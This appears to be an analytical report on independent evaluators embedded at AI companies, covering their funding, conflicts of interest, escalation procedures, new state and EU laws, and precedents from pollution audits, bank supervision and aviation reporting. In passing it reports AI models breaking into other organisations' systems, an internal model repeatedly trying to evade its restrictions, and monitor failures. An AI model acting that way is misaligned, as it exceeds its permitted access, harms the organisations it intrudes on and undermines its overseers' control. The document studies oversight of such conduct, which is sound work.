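A study of air pollution monitoring comes closer to showing avoided testing. American local governments run many of the monitors that determine whether their own areas meet federal standards, so a bad reading can bring them stricter rules. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) checked whether monitors stopped sampling on days when the same governments had warned residents to expect dirty air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on those days. The researchers examined more than 1,300 monitors nationwide and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

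Governments, not companies, ran these monitors, and most of the monitors showed no such pattern. But the study detected missing measurements without a leak or a confession, because the air-quality warnings recorded what officials expected before they decided whether to measure. An AI company's internal forecasts could serve the same purpose. If staff predict that a model will do badly on a test of deception and the company then cancels the test, a reviewer who has seen the prediction has good reason to ask why.

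### Companies that published their own incidents

AI companies have also disclosed embarrassing findings that they could have tried to keep quiet. In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own models breaking into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's account concerned Hugging Face, and Anthropic's covered three cases involving misconfigured test environments.

OpenAI was under some pressure to disclose, because Hugging Face had its own staff and logs and might have discovered the intrusion and made it public. A company in that position does better to publish first, with an explanation and a list of repairs, than to let the victim report it. Anthropic probably could have stayed silent more easily. The owners of the three systems might have noticed the intrusions, but they would have had more trouble tracing them to an AI model in a safety test. As far as outsiders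 can judge, some of those cases might never have come out.

OpenAI's account of the internal-only model that kept trying to get around its restrictions is better evidence of openness. The behaviour took place inside the company, and OpenAI had already restricted access to the model. An employee might have leaked the story, but no outside victim could have discovered it. OpenAI published it anyway, along with the changes it had made to its monitoring, which counts against any simple claim that AI companies hide whatever they can.

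It is hard to say how much harm came from the disclosures themselves. The research delays that OpenAI reported after the Hugging Face break-in came mostly from the incident and from repairs that OpenAI would have had to make even if the incident had stayed secret. Publicity caused OpenAI other problems. Amodei used the episode to argue for slowing AI development, and Altman then felt he had to match Amodei's promise of access for outside reviewers.

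The rewards of publishing are also hard to measure. By letting METR and Redwood Research investigate, OpenAI got an account of the break-in that outsiders could trust more than its own. Anthropic's disclosures made its calls for stricter oversight more credible, because it had admitted that it needed more oversight itself. Other developers could learn from both companies' mistakes. There is no public evidence that either company gained customers by publishing, or lost many. A developer that kept similar incidents secret would have avoided the criticism and could still have learned from what the other two published.

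Both companies also chose which incidents to disclose. They published ones they had already investigated and at least partly fixed, which are the easiest kind to publish. Nobody outside the companies knows how many others they left out. A harder test of a company's willingness to disclose would be a flaw it had found but couldn't fix in a model it was about to sell.

### Has an embedded reviewer had this effect?

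The Meta case shows that a company can respond to exposure by restricting its own research. But Haugen took documents without permission, and much of Meta's response was aimed at preventing leaks. Savage testified that Meta told researchers the new censorship would protect them from being part of future leaks. An embedded reviewer has permission to be there, signs a confidentiality agreement and gives the company a chance to comment before publishing. That should worry managers less than a leak would, though a reviewer who can search the records for years is also more likely to find something damaging.

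Meta's research on the 2020 American election is a closer precedent. The company worked with two lead academics, who chose 15 more. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says that Meta had no authority to restrict their findings. Michael Wagner, who observed the project as an outsider, told Tech Policy Press that the work was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the academics had "independence by permission" and the project was not a model for later ones. Meta was therefore giving outsiders the right to publish unfavourable findings while it kept control of Mercury. It could do both because it decided which questions went to which team.

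No public evidence shows an AI company cutting back its own research because of an embedded reviewer. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitors in March 2026, and seven months later Anthropic gave a larger METR team much broader access. But those findings were fairly mild, and Anthropic had volunteered. OpenAI's record is mixed. It let METR investigate the break-in, dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact, and then signed METR up for another assessment on narrow terms. OpenAI has not said that METR's findings influenced the dismissal or the terms, and neither event shows that it ran fewer tests.

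It is also too early to expect such evidence. Meta tightened control of its research in 2021, but the researchers didn't testify until 2025, and Zuckerberg's email came out only in 2026. The first standing review team at an AI company started work in October 2026. If a manager there had decided in November to drop an awkward test, outsiders probably wouldn't know by December and might not know by 2030.

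A reviewer could find out sooner by keeping a copy of the company's test plans from before the review began. If tests of deception fell from a fifth of the plan in September to a twentieth the following spring, the company might have a good explanation, such as a shortage of computing power. But the reviewer could check whether the company had cut other tests as much, and ask the engineers who had proposed the missing deception tests why those tests never ran.

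## Who pays, selects and can dismiss the reviewer

If a reviewer finds that a company's plans no longer include tests of deception, the reviewer has to ask the company why. The people who answer may also decide whether to invite the reviewer back.

A company can influence a reviewer through fees, future access, approval of the reviewer's staff and renewal of the agreement, even if it never mentions them. A report on AI risk involves many small judgements, such as whether to call a fault "serious" or "notable", or whether to spend the last week checking an odd result. Suppose a competent reviewer could reasonably decide ten of these either way. A reviewer with nothing at stake would decide about five in the company's favour, while one who hopes to be invited back might decide eight that way and could honestly defend each decision.

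A company can also get gentler reports by choosing which reviewers to keep, even if every reviewer reports exactly what they believe. Suppose half the available reviewers are strict and object to 60% of borderline practices, and the other half are lenient and object to 20%. Each examines one such practice a year, and the company renews only those who didn't object. After one year a third of the remaining reviewers are strict, and after two years only a fifth are. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and compulsory disclosure of financial ties.

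A company's power to approve the reviewer's staff can have the same effect. A company has good reason to reject somebody with ties to a foreign government. But if it may also screen for conflicts of interest, it could reject somebody who has criticised it in public, and the reviewer may learn not to propose such people. Reviewers could publish how many of their staff a company rejected and why, just as Transluce will publish what access OpenAI refuses.

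### Money and access

A reviewer who depends on a company's fees can seek money from donors, a government or a pooled fund instead. Access is harder to replace, because only OpenAI can let a reviewer see its training records. An unpaid reviewer may be more dependent than a paid one. A large accounting firm that loses a client has hundreds of others, but only about half a dozen companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that loses access to two of them can no longer review about a third of the field.

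Access to AI companies also helps an evaluator attract donors and good researchers. An evaluator that takes no money from the companies could therefore still shrink if they ended its access.

METR takes no fees, but it has admitted that it depends on good relations with the companies it evaluates. This influenced the design of its early 2026 pilot and made it reluctant to contest redactions. An evaluator with guaranteed access could have been less accommodating, even with the same funding.

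### How the reviewers of 2026 support themselves

METR is funded by donations from sources including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* adds that the organization accepts no compensation for evaluating models.

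METR does accept free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. These can be worth a lot: a thief used up $600,000 of METR's credits in three weeks. Tokens for testing a company's own model are part of the access, like a desk. But METR also uses free tokens for its other research and its engineering, and a company that was unhappy with a report could stop supplying those. METR could reduce this risk by using donated money to buy the tokens for its general work.

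*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. He also notes that METR had about 35 employees while Anthropic had thousands, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The essay traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at RAND to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof the money was meant for METR.

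The points about size and removal are sound, and they rule out Amodei's comparison with a bank supervisor, whose access doesn't depend on the bank's consent. The link through RAND is too indirect to matter much for an organisation with so many donors. The essay also appeared before METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report, in which METR corrected Anthropic on a fairly mild matter even though Anthropic can remove it as a reviewer.

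Transluce and its staff take no payment for the OpenAI pilot. OpenAI pays for computing and must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce will probably be writing up its findings in January while negotiating the terms of the larger assessment that follows, which could make it harder to be blunt.

Apollo Research already excludes people with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but Apollo itself has a long working relationship with OpenAI. It lists joint work on training against scheming, on models' awareness of tests and on their preference for pleasing graders, all of which needed OpenAI's cooperation. Apollo also promotes a tool called Watcher, so if OpenAI became a significant customer, Apollo would need to disclose that.

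Goodfire has its own software platform, and OpenAI is an attractive customer. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value their independence or expect the company to be worth more later. But Goodfire may get another offer, and its owners would lose a great deal of money by antagonising the most likely buyer. This incentive matters less while Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it would matter very much if OpenAI cited Goodfire's findings as independent evidence that a model was safe.

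### Anthropic's billion-dollar reviewer

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture involves the largest sum. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the tests of Anthropic's models and safeguards.

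Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. When it announced this, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). This is candid, but Anthropic could have offered its own billion to start a pool.

The two companies also do other business together. In December 2025 they agreed to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, as TechInformed reported, and to supply Claude Code to tens of thousands of Accenture's developers. Anthropic described a joint centre where the two would design products for Accenture's clients. Accenture therefore earns money when businesses adopt Claude, so a damaging finding about Claude could hurt Accenture's sales even if Anthropic paid nothing for the evaluation.

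In its October update, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could claim that it doesn't depend on Anthropic financially, because Anthropic's $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.

The bankruptcy of the energy company Enron is a good reason to distrust that percentage. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, a little under half of it for the audit and the rest for consulting and other services. This was less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, but the partners in its Houston office had built their careers on Enron, and many of their staff worked permanently in Enron's building. When Enron complained in 2001 about Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist who had objected to its accounting, Andersen took him off Enron's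 work. Enron went bankrupt that December, and Andersen collapsed the following year. Faculty's share of revenue from Anthropic would be far more informative than Accenture's, because what matters is how much the people who write the report depend on the client.

### The open letter's five conditions

The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter asked for more than access. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, so they have an interest in the terms, but Geoffrey Hinton and many academics signed too. Their conditions are roughly these:

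1. Evaluators are independent. They keep full editorial control, disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and have no other significant business with the company. Neither a frontier company's ownership nor a reward that depends on the findings is acceptable.
2. Each company hosts several organisations covering different risks, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
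3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can talk to the board without a filter. The company may redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies don't retaliate against unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on funding even after reaching them.
5. Access equals that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

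The first, third and fifth conditions depend on the individual agreement.

| Arrangement | Independence | Transparency | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Largely met: no fee, but free tokens | Partly met: METR disclosed redactions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Roughly met, by Anthropic's description |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Not met: extensive other business | Many details still open at the announcement | Promised |
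| Transluce at OpenAI | Largely met: no fee and editorial control, but OpenAI approves staff | Partly met: Transluce can report refusals but can't publish results on internal-only models | Not met |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Its evaluators can have no financial interest in OpenAI; a history of joint research | Partly met: Apollo can explain redactions, but needs attestation or other proof for what employees say | Not met |
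| Goodfire at OpenAI | Doubtful: the work resembles a contract | Limited: Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's staff and publishes some findings | Deep but narrow |

METR is as independent at OpenAI as it is at Anthropic, but its first assessment at OpenAI covers only one training run, so its access there is also too limited.

OpenAI does well on the second condition, the number of organisations, but less well on their range, since all four are working on alignment or monitoring. Anthropic's three organisations cover more kinds of risk because one of them, SecureBio, tests for biological dangers.

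The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Anthropic could stop paying Accenture, though OpenAI can't cut off the donations to METR or Transluce. But either company could decline to invite a reviewer back, and no law would require it to give a reason. The letter's ban on rewards that depend on findings has the same weakness, because a fixed fee still depends on the findings if the company renews only the reviewers it likes. A company could limit its power to dismiss reviewers by agreeing to end a review early only for a stated breach of security. Its board's safety committee would have to approve the decision, and the reviewer would be free to publish an account of it.

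Reviewers can at least make their terms easier to compare. The Forum publishes a standard set of operating conditions called AEF-1, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that changing auditors' incentives changes what they report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

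Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants and chose about half at random for a new system with four changes:

- The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
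- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Engineers took measurements at some of those plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions.

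Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Out of every 100 plants, auditors would have passed 93, and at least 52 of those, more than half, were over the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Many auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully on the plants in the new one. The false reports under the old system therefore came more from the system itself than from dishonest auditors.

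The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or roughly a fifth of the usual spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harsh penalties for extreme violators, and honest reports would now expose them.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Central payment might have done little if nobody had repeated the measurements.

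### What would work for AI

Central payment is the easiest of the four to copy. AI companies could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent board could spend it on reviews. This would work even with only a few evaluators, though they would still depend on the companies for access.

Random assignment is much harder because it requires interchangeable reviewers. Any of Gujarat's auditors could measure smoke, but SecureBio can't replace Apollo Research in a study of scheming. In a weaker version, the fund's board would choose among the evaluators qualified for each question, and the company could object only on stated security grounds, so it couldn't keep only its most lenient reviewers.

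Repeating measurements could in one respect work better for AI than for pollution. A company can save a checkpoint so that a second team can run the same test on it months later, whereas smoke disperses. The two teams could also separately attack the same version of a monitor and compare how often it failed. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, which would be responsible for arranging such checks.

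Many of the most important questions have no measurement that a reviewer could repeat. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that researchers have not agreed on how to test whether more capable models would try to escape or weaken human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. Cotra worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, since companies seldom make structured claims that anyone could cleanly check.

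This makes paying reviewers for accuracy, the fourth change, a bad idea for now. If two teams disagree about how likely a model is to deceive its developers, nobody can say which was accurate. Paying reviewers to match a second team's judgement would teach them to guess what that team will think, and a reviewer who gave an unusual but correct warning would lose money. The fund could reserve accuracy bonuses for narrow questions, such as how many of 100 attacks a monitor missed, and pay a flat fee for all other questions.

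Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding a legal limit, whereas an honest report on an AI company might have no consequences.

Reviewers do have some power, however, because they are scarce. Altman has publicly promised independent evaluation, so a break with METR would embarrass OpenAI, and few respected organisations could replace METR. Evaluators could use this power by agreeing on minimum terms and refusing anything less. The September letter was a step towards this, but it doesn't bind its signatories, and a company can still choose whichever evaluator asks for the least.

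### Inspectors inside banks

Bank examiners are a useful test of how much it helps to pay and appoint reviewers independently of the company they review. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stations teams at the largest banks it supervises. The banks can't choose the examiners, refuse them entry or dismiss them.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) found that supervisors deferred too much to banks, which made them less aggressive in looking for problems and following up on them. Staff were afraid to speak up, and the search for consensus inside the Fed watered down their findings. One employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job, as examiners began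 to see things the bank's way. Beim recommended hiring people who would think critically and challenge their superiors.

The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, in 2011 and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to change that finding and that she was dismissed because she refused. The Fed denied this and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding whose account was right.

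Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In one, examiners were preparing to ask Goldman about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander that a senior supervisor thought legal but shady. A colleague suggested assuring Goldman that they were curious and weren't criticising it, to avoid discouraging it from disclosing such deals in future.

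Goldman neither paid nor could dismiss the official who made that remark, but the official still depended on the bank for access. Examiners can legally demand documents, but they have to know which ones to demand, and that is much easier to learn from a bank that volunteers information. An AI evaluator with guaranteed funding and a guaranteed place inside the company would still depend to some extent on the company volunteering information.

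Segarra also described pressure from her own employer. An evaluator should therefore protect dissent within its own team, for example by letting any member attach a short disagreement to the report. The letter's signatories ask companies to let evaluators share differences between organisations, but a difference between two people in the same organisation may be more revealing.

### Rotation at nuclear power stations

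America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power stations since the late 1970s, normally at least two to a site. The commission hires the inspectors and assigns them to sites, though the plant's operator must provide them with an office. The commission's regulations entitle inspectors to "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular plant employees, which is close to what AI evaluators have been asking for. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is on the way.

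The commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, so the industry largely pays the inspectors' salaries. But a power station operator that dislikes a report can't pay less or ask for a different inspector. Industry money is fairly harmless when the inspected company can't control it, which is encouraging for a pooled fund in AI.

The commission also generally limits inspectors to seven years at one site. That is long enough to learn how the plant works, but it keeps them from spending a whole career among the same people.

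These rules have not prevented every failure. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear station in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. The damage had built up over several years while resident inspectors worked at the site. The inspectors had the right to look almost anywhere, but nobody had grasped what the rust and acid deposits meant.

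### The case for staying longer

Davis-Besse also supports the main objection to keeping reviewers at a distance, which is that someone unfamiliar with the company may see the sign of a problem without recognising it. If a reviewer needs eight weeks to learn a company's systems, Transluce's six-week pilot will end before its staff have learned them. Apollo Research's four months would leave a little over half the time for informed work, and a two-year posting would leave 92%.

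Research on financial auditors supports this too. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, found that companies' accounts were of lower quality in the first two or three years with an auditor than in the middle years, with no evidence that they worsened in long relationships. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) found that auditors of companies that went bankrupt had more often failed to warn investors when the engagement was in its early years. Unlike the Gujarat researchers, neither team could assign auditors at random, and a company that expects trouble may change auditors, which would make new ones look worse than they are.

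Working with the same reviewer repeatedly can also make a company more candid. Engineers are more willing to show an embarrassing log to someone who handled the last one fairly. Anthropic let METR see and use its private figures in the autumn, after the two had worked together on earlier reviews for a year. A new evaluator would probably have waited longer for that access.

Familiarity with a company probably helps reviewers find problems but makes them less willing to press them. An evaluation organisation can keep much of the benefit by staying at the company while rotating its staff. If a team of six replaced two members every six months, each person would serve 18 months and four would always know the systems. The organisation could also have someone who has never worked at the company compare each draft report with the team's notes and ask why a fault described as "serious" in the notes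 has become "notable" in the report.

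## Rules that could make a damaging finding harder to hide

A reviewer with secure funding and long experience of a company can still write a report that the company files away. The company decides whether to have a review at all, and it usually decides who hears about a fault and when. Contracts and laws could take some of these decisions away from it.

### Reports to people above management

Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's public account of its work on Anthropic's monitors in March 2026 described no formal procedure for a fault that Anthropic refused to repair. METR didn't need one for the bug that left subagents unmonitored, because Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours after METR found it. But a company has less reason to hurry if a repair would delay an important release.

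The same paper proposes an escalation procedure with three levels. A named senior employee is responsible for the company's response to every finding. If a problem is very serious or stays unresolved, the reviewer takes it to an oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, the reviewer sends a government body a largely unredacted report. The contract defines those cases beforehand, along with anything the company may still redact from the report.

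Managers with a stake in a release would then no longer be the only people who know about a fault. What happens next depends on what the recipient can force the company to do.

Under a 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI's committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee will receive Transluce's complete findings. If a finding concerns a model that nobody plans to release, the power to halt a release doesn't help, and the committee would have to rely on its more general power to require safety measures.

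Anthropic's trust can choose a majority of the company's directors. If the board ignored an alarming finding, the trustees could replace directors, but they can't order engineers to repair a monitor. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. As of early December 2026, neither the trust nor the board was publicly known to have overruled management because of an outside reviewer's finding, so it is unknown whether they would.

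A government body can do more, but only if a law gives it the power and its staff understand the report. In California and Illinois, AI incident reports go to the state's emergency-management agency, which mostly deals with fires, floods and storms. Charnock and colleagues also expect some companies to avoid hosting reviewers if hosting is voluntary and a finding could be reported to the government.

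A company could keep a finding at the lowest level by promising a repair and then not making it. Unless the reviewer is there continuously, nobody independent may notice until the next review. The contract could prevent this by requiring that any serious fault go to a higher level if the reviewer hasn't confirmed the repair within, say, 60 days.

### Terms that both sides fix in advance

The company and the reviewers can agree on the scope, the publication date and the grounds for redaction before the review, when neither knows whom the terms will favour. If they negotiate over publication after they know the result, the company can bargain over the result itself. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum also asks companies to limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements, which can otherwise override a generous publication clause.

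A rule against silent withdrawal is easy to write. Under the exit clause that Charnock and colleagues describe, a company that blocked the findings would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the review. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Reviewers could add to that protected description the number of serious faults they had found and the number the company hadn't fixed. Publishing these two numbers would reveal no trade secrets, and readers would know something was wrong even if the company redacted everything else.

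Medicine provides some evidence that setting terms in advance changes what gets published. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register that measure in advance. Other things had changed too, but researchers who have publicly named their main measure can't easily switch to one with better results.

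Rules also need somebody to enforce them. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to post results under American law. Only 41% met the one-year deadline, and the government had not fined anyone for missing it. A reviewer's contract could avoid relying on an enforcer by letting the reviewer publish on the agreed date without further permission.

A company could still run a potentially embarrassing test privately before it signs, then agree to generous terms on a subject where it knows it will do well. Asking it to list the tests it has already run on that subject would make this harder.

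### What the new laws require

Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. A law covering every large developer would keep companies that volunteer for outside review from ending up worse off than those that refuse. Four sets of rules partly do this.

| Rules | Dates | Main duty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | Annual independent audit; incident reports within 72 hours | The audit tests compliance with the company's own framework |
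| EU Code of Practice | Published in July 2025; the Commission can enforce the underlying law since August 2026 | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Companies choose whether to sign |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days | No audit |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | No audit; no protection for whistleblowers |

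Illinois goes furthest. Its bill passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it in July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law sets requirements for the auditor's competence and for publishing the audit report, and it requires screening for conflicts of interest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer may remove sensitive material from what it publishes but must keep the unredacted information for five years (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), so an investigator could later check whether a removal was honest.

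The audit is narrower than an embedded review. Each company writes a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and the auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements for that framework. A company that promises little will comply more easily, and an auditor could pass it without asking whether its latest model deceives people. The developer also hires the auditor, as polluting plants did under the system in Gujarat that produced many false reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes criteria for the auditor's financial independence, but a ban on other financial ties wouldn't stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one.

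The European code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, which is closer to what embedded reviewers do. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for a suitable evaluator early and in good faith and couldn't find one. Companies could use the second exception as an excuse while qualified evaluators are scarce. The code also requires signatories to give some outside researchers free access for testing after release, and generally bars companies from delaying publication of the researchers' findings for more than 30 business days. Meta refused to sign the code. Companies that don't sign must satisfy the European Union's AI Act in some other way, but neither the code nor the Act may cover a model that never reaches the European market.

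### Why incident reports miss most findings

The Californian, New York and Illinois laws are otherwise very similar, according to DLA Piper (2026). All three require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to officials and send them assessments of catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

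Most of what a reviewer finds, such as a monitor missing 30 of 100 trial attacks, is not an incident that a company would have to report. Even the Hugging Face break-in may not qualify under California's law, because it injured nobody and did little economic damage. It might still qualify under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and the test was not designed to provoke such behaviour. A company's lawyers could dispute each of those conditions.

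In Illinois, the 72-hour deadline also starts only once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred (Cooley, 2026, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*). According to *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic discovered its models' three break-ins only months later, when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. Under such a law, Anthropic could have complied fully without knowing about the break-ins, and the search would have created the duty to report them. A deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor. Good internal reporting also helps, because otherwise the people who file reports may never learn what an engineer knows. OpenAI introduced a new internal process for this in September 2026, when it disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI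 discloses six new safety incidents*).

The public may not see the reports either, because Illinois exempts some of the information from its freedom-of-information law. Fines are also small. California and New York cap them at $1 million for a first violation. If a company expects a finding to cost it $40 million in sales and lawsuits, that fine won't be enough to make it report.

The Illinois law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This duty has had less attention, but it is the most promising one for embedded review. The summaries can cover weaknesses that haven't yet caused harm. The company writes them itself, but a reviewer already inside the company could compare each summary with the underlying assessment and tell the state if the two didn't match.

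The FRONTIER Act, a broader proposal before Congress, would license independent organisations to judge whether companies' frameworks actually keep catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds, according to Freedman and Hadfield. The Illinois audit largely leaves that question out. Freedman isn't neutral, because he runs Fathom, a group that campaigns for this kind of verification. But it is hard to answer his point that if OpenAI or Anthropic had kept quiet about the 2026 incidents, no institution would have had the job of uncovering them.

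### How much an audit can promise

A legal duty to have an audit does little if companies can satisfy it with a superficial one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far an auditor relied on the company's word. The first corresponds to the best practice of January 2026, when the proposal appeared. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

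With such a scale, a company couldn't buy a light check and advertise it as a thorough one. The proposal also attaches conditions to every conclusion, so a finding that monitoring works would lapse automatically if the company replaced the monitor. Customers and insurers could see that a certificate was out of date.

If auditors assign the level to their own work, they will be tempted to set it too high. The proposed "auditor of auditors" could revoke the accreditation of those who did. The proposal also suggests that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy. A company that refused such an audit would lose the contract.

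### Safe harbours for those who report themselves

Deadlines and audits make a damaging finding riskier to hide. Rules can also include a safe harbour, which reduces the penalties for admitting one. The best-known example is in aviation.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

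A pilot who makes a mistake can send NASA a report within ten days. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The FAA may still record a violation it learns of in another way, but it waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

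That number shows that people will report mistakes when it is safe. It doesn't show how many accidents the system prevented, because the whole country adopted it at once and flying became safer for many other reasons. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many pilots stayed silent.

Protecting safety reports can also turn into hiding them. NASA separately surveyed thousands of pilots about safety problems, and in 2007 it refused to release the results, partly because they might damage public confidence in airlines. It published a redacted version after an outcry. Reports also don't help if the recipient ignores them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found that the FAA already had data on thousands of close encounters near the airport.

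AI developers could use a similar system for near misses. If Anthropic had noticed its misconfigured test environments at the time and reported them to a neutral body, other companies could have checked theirs. Anonymity would be much weaker than in aviation, though, because rivals can often guess which of half a dozen companies a report describes.

The aviation system protects individuals. The closest precedent for protecting companies is environmental law. In the early 1990s the brewer Coors studied its own air pollution, found that brewing released far more than regulators had assumed, and told the state of Colorado. The state proposed a penalty of about $1 million. Colorado then passed a law to protect companies that audit themselves. Oregon had passed the first such law a year earlier, and more than 20 states eventually did the same.

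These laws offer two kinds of protection. Immunity spares a company the penalty if it reports and repairs the violation. Privilege lets it keep the audit document secret, even from a court. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed privilege, and since 1995 it has offered reduced penalties instead. To qualify, a company must find the problem itself, report it promptly and repair it. The company must still pay back whatever it gained by breaking the law, and serious harm or repeated violations disqualify it.

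Researchers have found mixed results:

- A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that state audit laws had little effect on whether plants audited themselves.
- Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found that violations reported under the federal policy were mostly minor, often failures of paperwork.
- Short and Toffel (2008) found that plants were more likely to confess if they had immunity, and also if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them.
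- Toffel and Short (2011) found that plants which reported themselves went on to improve their compliance.

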